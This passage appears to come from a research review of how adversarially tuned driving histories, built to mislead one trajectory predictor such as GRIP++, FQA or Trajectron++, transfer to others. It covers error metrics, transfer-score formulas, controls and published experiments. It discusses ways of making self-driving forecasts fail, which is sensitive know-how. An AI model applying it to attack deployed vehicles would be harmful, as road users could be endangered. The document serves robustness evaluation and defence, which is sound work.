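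Average displacement error (ADE) can be a poor measure of how a predictor affects driving. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) connected MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer to the same planner, ran 9,059 nuScenes scenarios, and scored each drive for collisions, jerkiness and travel time. Scenes with a lower ADE tended to have slightly worse driving, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40, and ADE had almost no relation to collisions. The paper's own score, which also rewards varied forecasts in critical scenes, correlated with better driving, but only at 0.18 to 0.27.

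These correlations compare different scenes. Fast traffic on an open road could produce both large errors in metres and quick, uneventful trips. Attack studies compare the same scene before and after a change, so a larger error may still mean more danger there. But two metres of extra error may be more dangerous in one scene than in another. Errors in the vehicle's own plans need the same caution. In one set of simulations in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from drives that ended in a collision lay closer to the human path (a median of 1.2 metres) than plans from completed drives (2.0 metres).

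### When the best of several paths gets the grade

Measures such as minADE count only the error of whichever of K predicted paths, often six, is closest to the true path, so an attack that changes only the probabilities assigned to those paths can leave the score unchanged.

Suppose a predictor gives a neighbouring car two possible paths, straight on with a weight of 0.9 and a lane change with a weight of 0.1. An attack reverses the weights but leaves the paths unchanged. If the car goes straight, the vehicle using the predictor may brake for a lane change that never happens, but minADE and minFDE stay the same.

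The Brier-minFDE partly corrects this. *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) defines it as the final error plus (1 − p)², where p is the weight the predictor gives the best path. In the example, p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the added term grows from 0.01 to 0.81. The term can never exceed one, so even a complete reversal of the predictor's weights raises the score by no more than an extra metre of position error would.

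*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which introduced Waymo's motion dataset, shows that minADE keeps improving as a predictor submits more paths, whatever their weights. Its alternative is mean average precision (mAP), a metric borrowed from object detection. mAP counts a heavily weighted path that ends in the wrong place as a false positive, so it would register the reversal. But it first ranks all the forecasts in a dataset by weight, so it can't score a single scenario.

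Best-of-K also affects what predictors learn. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) summarises critics' argument that a model trained to optimise best-of-K learns roughly the square root of the true probabilities. If the true odds are nine to one, the model would tend towards three to one. The study still uses best-of-K to stay comparable with standard datasets.

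This matters for transfer because predictors differ in how many paths they output and how widely those paths spread. FQA and GRIP++ output one path each. MTR, like several other models built for Waymo's benchmark, generates 64 and discards near-duplicates. Knoche and colleagues describe this as a way to cover more of the possible endpoints. Under best-of-K, a scenario tuned on GRIP++ could therefore appear not to transfer to MTR even if MTR's most likely path was as wrong as GRIP++'s.

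Zhang and colleagues avoid this by grading only Trajectron++'s most likely path, as they do for the two single-path models. But this can exaggerate sensitivity. If a predictor's weights on paths in two different lanes shift from 51 and 49 percent to 49 and 51, its most likely path switches lanes even though the weights have barely changed. Reporting the most likely path, the best of K and the change in weights together would reveal both distortions.

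### Four transfer scores

The measure also affects how much two models' failures seem to overlap, even without an attack. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two planners, Poutine and RAP, on 151 difficult scenes. The two planners' worst tenths of scenes overlapped by 56 percent when ranked by ADE, but by only 25 percent when ranked by a score based on human ratings. When people instead marked each plan that added a danger compared with an expert's driving, the marked scenes overlapped by 73 percent.

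Sun and colleagues conclude that their danger labels are more reliable than ADE for finding shared hard cases. However, the labels cover 65 percent of Poutine's scenes and 51 percent of RAP's, and two random lists of those sizes would overlap by about 40 percent (shared scenes divided by scenes on either list). The ADE lists each cover a tenth of the scenes, and two random lists of that size would overlap by about 5 percent. Relative to chance, the ADE lists agree at least as strongly as the danger labels.

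Transfer scores have the same problem, because each implies a different definition of no transfer. To define the scores, let C(A) and C(B) be the clean errors of predictors A and B, and let E(A→B) be B's error on scenarios tuned on A, so that E(A→A) is A's error on scenarios tuned on A itself.

The simplest score is the hit share:

hit share = scenarios in which B's error exceeds its clean error / all scenarios

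Zhang and colleagues report a hit share of 90.25 percent across their three predictors. The hit share counts any increase in error, whether a centimetre or five metres, and harmless jitter would also raise the error in many scenes. A threshold makes the measure stricter, for instance by counting only forecasts pushed more than 1.85 metres to one side.

When a threshold defines success, the measured transfer rate also depends on which scenarios are in the denominator. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, argues for a conditional probability. For traffic scenarios, that means counting only those that worked on A and measuring what fraction also work on B. If scenarios that failed on A are included, a weak attack on A looks like poor transfer to B.

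The other three scores use the size of the error:

raw ratio = E(A→B) / E(A→A)

excess ratio = [E(A→B) − C(B)] / [E(A→A) − C(A)]

own-attack ratio = [E(A→B) − C(B)] / [E(B→B) − C(B)]

In an invented example, predictor A has an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.0 metre on clean traffic and 3.0 metres on scenarios tuned on it. Predictor B has an ADE of 2.0 metres on clean traffic, 5.0 metres on scenarios tuned on it, and 2.6 metres on the scenarios tuned on A.

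| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 2.6 / 3.0 | 87% |
| Excess ratio | (2.6 − 2.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) | 30% |
| Own-attack ratio | (2.6 − 2.0) / (5.0 − 2.0) | 20% |

The raw ratio makes it look as if nearly all of the harm transfers because it includes the error B already had. An inaccurate predictor can therefore get a high raw ratio even when the scenarios have no effect on it. If A's scenarios had done nothing to B, B's error would have stayed at 2.0, and the raw ratio would still have been 2.0 / 3.0, or 67 percent.

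Zhang and colleagues use the raw ratio and average it over six measures: ADE, FDE and the four directional deviations. Averaging lowers the floor, the score a scenario would get if it had no effect, because the directional deviations are close to zero on clean traffic. For scenarios tuned on GRIP++ and tested on FQA, the paper's error figures imply a floor of about 33 percent on ADE, 36 on FDE and roughly zero on the rest, or 11 percent overall. The floor differs for every pair of models, so two scores in the same table may not be comparable.

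The excess ratio removes the floor. Cao and colleagues average a version of it over ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate, but they define it by the "average percentage of increased error", which is ambiguous. In the invented example, the ratio is 30 percent if this means an increase in metres, but only 15 percent if it means an increase relative to each model's clean error (B's 30 percent rise divided by A's 200 percent). Either way, their published transfer percentages can't be compared with those of Zhang and colleagues.

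A low excess ratio doesn't show that B is robust. In the example, B's own attack adds 3.0 metres, more than A's adds to A, and the borrowed scenarios add only a fifth of that to B. The own-attack ratio measures this fraction directly, so it comes closest to what an assessor with a borrowed library needs to know. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar ratio for image models: the success rate of the transferred attack divided by the success rate of an attack on the target itself.

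The own-attack ratio has two drawbacks. Computing it requires at least query access to B, and an assessor with that access could attack B directly. It is therefore a research measure, computed on open models in the hope that it holds for closed ones. The ratio also depends on how good the attack on B is. If the search gets stuck, E(B→B) comes out too low and the ratio too high, perhaps above 100 percent. An own attack shows only the worst case found, unlike a certified radius, which is the size of input change within which a proven guarantee about the forecast holds.

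All three ratios become erratic when the denominator is small. If A's error rises by one centimetre in a scene and B's rises by ten, the excess ratio for that scene is 1,000 percent. Averaging the errors over all scenes before dividing is safer.

### Controls for a sound comparison

Even a good formula can count an effect as transfer when it has nothing to do with the source model. The most important control is random perturbation of the same size. In *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021) altered pedestrians' histories so that a predictor called D-Pool would forecast collisions between them. D-Pool forecast collisions in 7.3 percent of unaltered scenes, 17.6 percent of scenes with random noise averaging 20 centimetres, and 88.0 percent of scenes with tuned changes averaging only 4 centimetres. The tuning clearly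 mattered on D-Pool, but when a scenario is reused against another predictor, it needs to be compared with random noise on that predictor too.

In the invented example, suppose that random sways as large as those tuned on A had raised B's error from 2.0 to 2.5 metres. Then only 0.1 metres of the 0.6-metre increase would come from tuning on A, and the rest would come from B's poor predictions for any swaying car. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an early study of image classifiers, included a comparison with random noise. For traffic, the random sways should also obey the same physical limits as the tuned ones, or they will be easier to dismiss as sensor noise.

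Comparing against noise does not control for how altering a vehicle's approach can change what it would do next. If the altered approach makes the recorded turn impossible, every competent predictor will forecast something else, and all of them will show excess error, which would look like excellent transfer. Scenarios that keep the recorded manoeuvre possible reduce this problem.

Realism limits can matter more than the attack method. When Cao and colleagues reran Zhang and colleagues' search with its original limits, the ADE of AgentFormer with a map rose from 1.83 to 2.34 metres. With realistic limits on vehicle motion, it rose only to 1.88 metres, an increase about a tenth as large. An own-attack ratio is therefore meaningless unless A's scenarios and B's own attack are subject to the same limits.

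Results also depend on how large a change the attack may make. On ApolloScape, Zhang and colleagues' attacks raised ADE by 239 percent when points could move up to a metre, and by 86 percent when they could move up to 20 centimetres. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that which of two image classifiers is more robust can depend on the permitted size or the number of search steps, so a curve over several sizes is more informative than a single figure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues note that large changes may damage an image so much that any model fails, and they use small ones as their main test.

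Researchers need to train each network several times before attributing a difference to architecture, because two copies of one network trained from different random starting points differ somewhat. In *TREND* (2020), 90 percent of adversarial images transferred for an image classifier trained with one standard optimiser, and 98 percent when the same classifier was trained with another. A fair experiment would train several copies of GRIP++ and several of MTR, then measure transfer between copies of GRIP++ as well as from GRIP++ to MTR. If half of the excess carries over in both cases, architecture has little effect on transfer.

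Finally, all the predictors have to forecast the same road users over the same period. Errors in metres grow with the length of the forecast, and Zhang and colleagues' forecasts cover six seconds on nuScenes but three on ApolloScape. The length of the history also matters, because a sway that happened two seconds ago isn't in the input of a predictor that uses only the last second. Altering a car's history mainly distorts the forecast for that car, so averaging over every car in the scene dilutes the effect. Saadatnejad and colleagues tested transfer only among models that used the same prepared data, which excluded two models.

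Image researchers often keep only inputs that every model handles correctly before the attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) selected 5,000 such images. The equivalent for traffic would be scenes in which no predictor misses on clean data. Using only these scenes would prevent existing errors from counting as attack successes, but it would also remove the difficult junctions and sudden stops where a wrong forecast is most likely to matter.

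## Why a scenario found on one model can work on another

A swaying motion tuned to mislead GRIP++ can also mislead MTR if the same small movements of the car shift both forecasts in similar directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea as a formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware. The formula depends on the angle between two models' gradients, and nobody appears to have published that angle for a pair of motion predictors. The evidence from traffic is indirect and mostly concerns which inputs affect predictors' forecasts.

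### The angle between two gradients

Let x be a recorded history and δ a small change to it. A is the source model and B the target. B's gradient, gB, lists how fast B's error rises as each coordinate of the history increases. For a small enough change,

B's error at (x + δ) ≈ B's error at x + δ · gB

The attacker has access only to A. Among all changes of total length e, the one that raises A's error fastest points along A's gradient:

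δ = e × gA / ‖gA‖

Substituting this into the first line gives the harm to B:

rise in B's error ≈ e × (gA · gB) / ‖gA‖ = e × ‖gB‖ × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. Its cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, in which case the scenario improves B's forecast.

If e = 0.5 metres, B's gradient has a norm of 4 (metres of error per metre of movement) and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.2, a step along A's gradient raises B's error by 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres. A step of the same length along B's own gradient has a cosine of 1 and raises the error by 2.0 metres. The own-attack ratio is therefore 20 percent, and under this approximation it always equals the cosine. The norm of A's gradient cancels out, so being easy to mislead does not in itself make a model a better source.

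Two very simple predictors show how the norm and the angle differ. Both extend the car's path in a straight line for six steps. Predictor A takes the velocity from the last two observed positions, and B takes the average velocity over the last five steps. The error is the average deviation to the left. Moving the last observed point one metre to the left shifts A's forecast by 4.5 metres on average, and moving the point before it shifts the forecast by −3.5 metres. For B the last point counts for 1.7 and the point five steps earlier for −0.7. The norms are then 5.7 and 1.8, and the cosine is 0.73. With e = 0.5 metres:

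| Tuned on | Added deviation on A (metres) | Added deviation on B (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.85 | 0.67 |
| B | 2.08 | 0.92 |

The own-attack ratio is 73 percent in both directions. The excess ratio is 24 percent from A to B and 226 percent from B to A, because it also includes the difference in sensitivity between the two predictors. B is less sensitive than A, but A shares most of B's weakness.

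In their digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues trained sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. When a source's gradients aligned better with the target's, its attacks caused more error on the target, relative to attacks built against the target itself. The malware experiments showed the same pattern. Transfer also depended on how much the source's error surface changes when the source is retrained on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, the search for an attack tends to end at a point peculiar to one training run. Simpler, more strongly regularised sources had error surfaces that changed less, and their attacks transferred better. But Demontis and colleagues compared complexity only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so their result doesn't imply that FQA is a better source than MTR.

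Traffic research gives some support to the idea that the norm of the target's gradient affects transfer. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared three kinds of trajectory model on recordings from real intersections. All three had very low errors on clean data but reacted differently to attack, which the study attributes to differences in the sensitivity of what they had learned.

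### Where the approximation breaks

The formula assumes that error grows in proportion to the size of the change. A rough check against Zhang and colleagues' attacks on ApolloScape suggests that it grows more slowly. ADE rose by 86 percent at 20 centimetres and 239 percent at one metre, where proportional growth would have given 430 percent. Limits on acceleration probably account for some of the difference, since they restrict large movements more than small ones. Whatever the cause, gradients at the recorded history do not reliably predict the error a metre away.

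ADE adds another problem because it ignores direction. Suppose two predictors both forecast a car's path correctly, and a sway then shifts one forecast a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. ADE rises from zero to one metre for both. Leftward deviation rises for the first predictor but falls for the second, so their gradients on that measure are opposed, and an attack meant to push forecasts left has backfired on the second. Scenarios can therefore appear to transfer under ADE between predictors that react to the same movement in opposite ways.

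Attacks can transfer between vision models without alignment. *FlyHack* (2026) measured transfer and alignment among 56 networks, 50 modelled on a fly's visual system and six ordinary convolutional networks. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the average cosine was −0.08, so the formula predicts no transfer. Yet attacks of a fixed size transferred half the time, and attacks scaled to the minimum that fooled each source transferred 29 percent of the time. DTP-Attack's scenarios may also transfer less often than larger changes would, because they too stop at the smallest change that works on their source.

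Realism limits can change how closely two models' gradients align, because they restrict how an attacker can alter a history. Suppose the attacker can either drift the whole path slowly or jolt one point. If the source model's gradient over these two changes is (3, 4) and the target's is (3, −4), the cosine between them is −0.28. If the limits forbid jolts, only the drift components remain and the cosine is 1. If the limits forbade drift instead, the cosine would be −1. Any measurement of alignment between predictors would therefore have to cover only the changes the limits allow.

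The approximation fails most badly when a forecast jumps from one manoeuvre to another. When only the most likely path is graded, a sway of 10 centimetres might shift the weights without changing their order, leaving the error unchanged. At 15 centimetres the order flips, and the graded endpoint moves 3.5 metres sideways. The gradient at the start was zero, so it did not predict this jump. Transfer between two predictors graded this way is close to all or nothing in each scene, and depends on how close the target already was to switching its most likely path.

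It is unclear how often this happens. Li and colleagues altered the histories by only 0.12 to 0.45 metres, and sideways errors rose from near zero to more than 2 metres. That could be a jump, but the straight-line predictor A, which never jumps, also deviates by an average of 2 metres when the last point shifts by 0.45 metres.

### Why predictors might share weaknesses

Even where the formula holds, it doesn't explain why two gradients would align. At least four explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

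| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Predictors learn the same habits from the same recordings | Transfer falls if source and target were trained on different datasets |
| Realistic paths can vary in only a few ways | Transfer rises as the limits on motion get stricter |
| Predictors rely on the last few positions | Transfer falls if those positions stay fixed |
| Some traffic is hard for any observer to forecast | Random changes of the same size do about as much harm as tuned ones |

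Zhang and colleagues took their 90 percent hit share as evidence that scenarios exploit "common internal patterns" of prediction models. All four explanations could produce a high hit share, so that figure is not enough to choose between them.

Pedestrian predictors trained on the same data can make similar errors even when their architectures differ. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) trained a feedforward network and a recurrent one on four scenes and tested them on a fifth, outside a hotel, where most people walked at right angles to those in the training scenes. Both networks had an average displacement error of 1.59 metres. When the researchers switched to relative movements and rotated the training paths at random, both errors fell to 0.30 metres, so the two architectures had evidently picked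 up the same bias.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, outside traffic, how often attacks transferred between models depended on how features were correlated in the training data. Attacks transferred 98 percent of the time when all the features were correlated, 33 percent when they were correlated only in pairs, and 5 percent when they were uncorrelated. Attacks can also transfer between models that share no training examples, as they did between the digit classifiers of Demontis and colleagues.

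Vehicle predictors learn patterns specific to their training dataset, and *UniTraj* reports that their accuracy drops significantly on other datasets. But Zhang and colleagues trained all three of their predictors on ApolloScape before testing transfer on it, so their experiment can't separate the effect of data from that of architecture. An assessor would want to know which of the two explains transfer, because a manufacturer's predictor was probably trained on private recordings.

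A scenario may transfer more easily between models when their input has few dimensions, because two random directions then tend to overlap more. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about ±1/√d. That is ±0.29 for a history of six positions, which has 12 coordinates, and ±0.003 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 numbers. Requiring realistic paths reduces the number of available directions further, because real paths are smooth. *MotionDiffuser* (2023) rebuilt paths from Waymo's recordings using ten numbers per path, with an average error of 6 centimetres. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) found that polynomials of moderate degree describe real motion closely. *Off the Rails* (2026) altered camera images, which have many more dimensions, to mislead driving planners and found almost no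 transfer between different families of planner, although those planners differ in much besides the size of their input.

There are two objections to this explanation. First, the cosine between two random directions is negative as often as positive, so having fewer dimensions makes accidental alignment stronger but not harmful on average. Second, attacks may use the variation that compact descriptions of paths discard. *MotionDiffuser* treats fine, rapid variation in a path as irrelevant and possibly noise, but Zhang and colleagues found that unusually variable acceleration was the main mark of their adversarial paths. The explanation therefore fits scenarios with strict limits on motion, such as those set by a bicycle model, better than it fits theirs.

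Relying on recent positions would make predictors respond in the same direction, since any predictor that extends the latest movement will forecast a move to the left after a drift to the left. Schöller and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each step of a pedestrian's history influenced the forecast. The last step had 68 percent of the influence in the feedforward network and 80 percent in the recurrent one, and the step before it had about 8 percent in both. If the two networks respond to the last step in the same direction, these averages imply a cosine similarity of roughly 0.95 between their gradients. Retraining the networks with only the last step as input did not make their forecasts worse.

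That may be too strong for vehicles, and even for other pedestrian models. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* tested four learned predictors with shortened histories. One gained nothing from more than two positions and two others stopped improving at four, but the fourth kept improving with longer histories. Zhang and colleagues describe the vehicle predictor FQA as relying mainly on the last two positions, while changes at any position affect Trajectron++. AdvDO's stricter variant raised the prediction error even though it left the car's final position, speed and heading as recorded. Reliance on recent positions probably explains much of the shared weakness, but not all of it.

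Different predictors may rely on the same information, the car's own path. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found that the predictors they tested on standard benchmarks used only the target's past movement, even though these models were built to account for interactions. When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the ApolloScape scenes, the error under attack hardly changed.

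The last explanation is that some scenes would defeat any predictor. For example, a driver approaching a junction may not have given any sign of turning yet. *An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark* (2018) concludes that some changes of movement can't be forecast from the past path alone, however complex the model. In scenes with an average acceleration above 1 metre per second squared, all three of Zhang and colleagues' predictors did worse, with an ADE 31 percent higher than in calmer scenes.

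But a scene that was already hard adds to the excess error only if the alteration made it harder. Under attack, the gap in error between difficult and calm traffic shrank to 20 percent, so the attacks multiplied errors slightly more in calm traffic. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (2023) also found that disagreement between trained copies of a model was a better sign of a failed forecast than uncertainty about the motion itself. This suggests that many ordinary failures come more from the model than from the traffic.

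A direct test of whether scenarios transfer because the traffic is hard to predict would sort scenes by difficulty, using a measure that doesn't depend on any of the tested predictors. *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors* (2021) uses the error of a Kalman filter, a classical tracking method that here amounts to extending the path in a straight line. If transfer is just as strong in scenes where the filter does well on the unaltered recording, hard traffic isn't the cause of the transfer.

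### Sources trained to resist attack

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them. In image recognition it can also make the model a more dangerous source. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers this way. They then attacked a selection of small models, both standard and adversarially trained, and tested the altered images on larger ones. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer:

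| Source | Accuracy of standard targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The difference is large for adversarially trained targets and only six points for standard ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely less on texture and more on meaningful shapes, such as the head and legs of an ostrich. Other models also use these shapes, so damaging them would affect all the models.

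Their attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, so some of the harm may simply be damage to the image. Wang and colleagues used a limit of 4 to test transfer between a standard and an adversarially trained copy of one architecture. Attacks tuned on the standard copy fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4 percent of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6 percent of the time. The adversarially trained copy was still the better source, but its attacks rarely worked. The experiment also shows that a shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer.

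It is an open question whether any of this applies to motion predictors. A predictor trained on swaying cars might ignore small jitters, so a search against it would have to find movements that look much more like the start of a real lane change. Those movements would plausibly mislead other predictors too. But a car that moves this way may actually be about to change lanes, in which case predicting one isn't a mistake.

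## Scenarios tuned on one predictor and tested on another

At least six published experiments have taken scenarios tuned on one predictor and tested them on others. The results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer, partly because of differences in how the researchers ran the tests. Four of the experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and use an older generation of predictors. Only the newest, from 2025, includes AutoBot and Wayformer.

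### FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++

Zhang and colleagues tuned histories on each of these three predictors and tested them on the other two. They used 100 recorded scenes from ApolloScape, which has no maps, and each attack targeted a single forecast.

Although 90.25 percent of the borrowed histories made the target's forecast worse, the size of the effect varied widely. The table gives the transfer score, which is the raw ratio averaged over six error measures. The figures in brackets are approximate floors, meaning the scores that histories with no effect would have received, calculated from the paper's error figures.

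| Tuned on | Tested on FQA | Tested on GRIP++ | Tested on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 42.8% (12%) | 16.5% (8%) |
| GRIP++ | 60.8% (11%) | 100% | 15.5% (7%) |
| Trajectron++ | 64.7% (11%) | 39.5% (10%) | 100% |

The scores depend mainly on the target model. FQA scored above 60 percent, GRIP++ about 40 and Trajectron++ about 16, whichever model the histories came from. Subtracting the floors doesn't change their order, but the floor accounts for nearly half of Trajectron++'s score.

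These scores compare the harm to the target with the harm to the source. The own-attack ratio, which compares a borrowed history with one tuned on the target itself, takes a rough calculation. For GRIP++ histories tested on Trajectron++, the score exceeds its floor by 9 percentage points. Nine percent of GRIP++'s average displacement error (ADE) under attack, 7.14 metres, is about 0.6 metres. Trajectron++'s own attack added 5.8 metres, so the own-attack ratio for ADE would be about 11 percent. Repeating this for all six measures, on the assumption that the excess is the same for each, gives the following averages:

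- 5 to 10 percent with Trajectron++ as the target
- 25 to 40 percent with GRIP++ as the target
- 80 to 100 percent with FQA as the target

The gradient approximation predicts the same own-attack ratio in both directions, but these estimates differ greatly. Nearly all the harm carries over from Trajectron++ to FQA, but very little carries over from FQA to Trajectron++.

This may be because the approximation limits the total size of the change, while Zhang and colleagues let every position move by up to a metre. Suppose predictor A weights all six observed positions equally, predictor B uses only the last two, and both react to those two in the same direction. A scenario tuned on A moves all six positions by a full metre, so it harms B as much as a scenario tuned on B would. A scenario tuned on B moves only two positions, so it harms A a third as much as a scenario tuned on A would.

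Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that histories tuned on a model with fewer features cannot reproduce the full error in Trajectron++, which also uses speeds and accelerations derived from the positions. This explanation fits FQA, which relies on the last two positions, better than it fits GRIP++. Although GRIP++ reads the whole history, histories tuned on it added only about 0.6 metres to Trajectron++'s ADE by the same rough calculation, compared with 0.5 metres for those tuned on FQA.

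The paper reports no transfer results for random changes of the same size. This matters most for FQA, because a predictor that mainly extrapolates from the last two positions will forecast badly after almost any small change to them. Random changes might therefore have caused large errors too.

The scores are also weak evidence about sustained deception. When Zhang and colleagues required one path to mislead every forecast for three seconds, the average rise in ADE from attacks on the predictor they were built against fell from 239 to 142 percent, and the average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres. They did not report whether these longer attacks transfer.

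### Richer inputs and maps

Trajectron++ resisted borrowed histories, but its own attack hit it hard. The table gives ADE in metres before and after each predictor's own attack:

| Predictor | ApolloScape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
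| Trajectron++ with map | no map data | no map data | 2.69 → 6.81 |

On ApolloScape and NGSIM, Trajectron++ had the lowest error on clean traffic, but FQA had the lowest error under attack. The contrast was greatest on NGSIM, where the attack added 7.3 metres to Trajectron++'s error and only 1.6 metres to FQA's, even though the limits on acceleration were tightest there.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the inputs. Moving any one position also changes the speeds and accelerations that Trajectron++ computes from it, so an attacker can disturb more of the input. They recommend maps because a map doesn't depend on how the other car drives.

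The paper's evidence for maps is weaker than its text suggests. According to the text, the map cut Trajectron++'s ADE on nuScenes by 22 percent on clean traffic and 31 percent under attack. But the paper's error figures, shown above, give cuts of 49 percent on clean traffic and 22 percent under attack. The 31 percent matches the cut in final error under attack. The map made forecasts more accurate in both conditions, but the attack added more error with the map (4.1 metres) than without it (3.4 metres).

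The AdvDO experiments of Cao and colleagues, also on nuScenes, are slightly more favourable to maps. Their stronger attack added 1.32 metres of ADE to Trajectron++ with a map and 1.48 without. For AgentFormer, the increases were 1.56 and 1.61 metres. Trajectron++'s miss rate rose by 22 percentage points with a map and 36 without. However, AgentFormer's final error rose more with a map (1.94 metres) than without (1.19 metres). Maps improve accuracy, but neither study shows that they reliably reduce sensitivity to attack.

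### AgentFormer and Trajectron++

Cao and colleagues also tested transfer among these four predictors. The transfer rate was at least 77 percent when the source and target predictors shared a backbone (core network). They report that scenarios also transfer between backbones, apparently less well, but they give no rate for those pairs in the text.

Two models here shared a backbone, but only one used a map. A scenario could lose up to 23 percent of its effect between them, though they differed only in the map and a separate training run. A test between two copies trained in exactly the same way would have shown how much of the loss came from the map. Like Zhang and colleagues' test, this one didn't compare the scenarios with random changes. The transfer rate can fall to zero, but random swerves could also raise it.

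The AdvDO paper also raises doubts about the earlier transfer scores. With realistic limits on motion, Zhang and colleagues' search barely worked on any of the four predictors. The table gives ADE in metres:

| Predictor | Clean | Earlier search, realistic limits | AdvDO, final state fixed | AdvDO, initial state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
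| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

AdvDO found far more harmful drivable paths under realistic limits, so the predictors are still vulnerable to such paths. The older search apparently performs poorly under tight limits, perhaps because it shrinks the whole change whenever one part breaks a limit.

Zhang and colleagues measured transfer with the search's original limits, which on ApolloScape allowed a car to accelerate forwards at up to 9.9 metres per second squared. Some of the histories that transferred may therefore describe movements that no ordinary car could make. Nobody appears to have measured how much transfer would remain if those histories were excluded.

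An altered history can also worsen the forecasts for other road users. Cao and colleagues measured this effect separately and found it smaller than the effect on the attacking car's own forecast. Forecasts for bystanders had an ADE of 2.03 metres in AgentFormer and 1.98 metres in Trajectron++. If these figures are for the versions with maps, they are only 10 to 20 centimetres above the models' overall error without an attack.

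The forecast error for the attacking car was larger in AgentFormer than in Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because AgentFormer lets any road user's past directly affect any other's future. But such links should also make AgentFormer's forecasts for bystanders much worse, yet these were about as accurate as Trajectron++'s.

The effect of the attacks on driving also depended on the planner. Cao and colleagues ran 150 attacked scenes with two planners. When following a single six-second plan, a rule-based planner that keeps to the middle of the lane collided in 26 scenes, while a more flexible planner collided in 10 and left the road in 43. When the planners made a new plan every half second, the rule-based one collided in 12 scenes, and the flexible one collided in 7 and left the road in 23. The paper gives no counts for unattacked traffic, so the attacks may not have caused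 all of these failures.

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also tuned attacks on Trajectron++ and tested them on AgentFormer in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. The best result came with 500 queries, when the forecast path crossed the self-driving vehicle's planned path in 31 percent of cases. The paper calls these crossings collisions, although they occur only in the forecast.

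On Trajectron++, the attack reached 40 percent with 100 queries and 63 percent with 2,000. The effect on AgentFormer was therefore roughly half to three quarters as large. Scenarios from a cruder search on Trajectron++ transferred less well at every number of queries, which suggests that careful tuning on one predictor improves transfer to another.

### Pedestrians, with a random control

Of the six experiments, only the one by Saadatnejad and colleagues reports how a predictor responds to random changes in position. It concerns pedestrians, and it measures how often a predictor forecasts that the altered pedestrian will collide with someone. The four neural networks, S-LSTM, S-Att, S-GAN and D-Pool, differ largely in how they combine information about neighbouring people. Social Forces is an older, hand-written model in which pedestrians repel one another. The table gives the percentage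 of scenes with a forecast collision:

| Histories | S-LSTM | S-Att | S-GAN | D-Pool | Social Forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 7.8 | 9.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 0 |
| Tuned on S-LSTM | 89.8 | 53.0 | 40.8 | 88.4 | 0.7 |
| Tuned on S-Att | 82.7 | 86.4 | 59.7 | 81.3 | 0.7 |
| Tuned on S-GAN | 85.1 | 57.8 | 85.0 | 55.6 | 1.3 |
| Tuned on D-Pool | 68.3 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 88.0 | 0.6 |

Among the neural networks, the own-attack ratio ranges from 38 percent, when scenarios tuned on S-LSTM are tested on S-GAN, to about 100 percent, when they are tested on D-Pool. Attacks transferred far less to Trajectron++ in Zhang and colleagues' test.

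Saadatnejad and colleagues tested random noise only on D-Pool. Noise averaging 20 centimetres made it forecast collisions in 17.6 percent of scenes. Histories tuned against the other three networks did so in 56 to 88 percent, although the attacks on those networks changed the histories by only 3 to 6 centimetres on average. Most of the effect on D-Pool therefore came from the tuning, even though it was done on another model.

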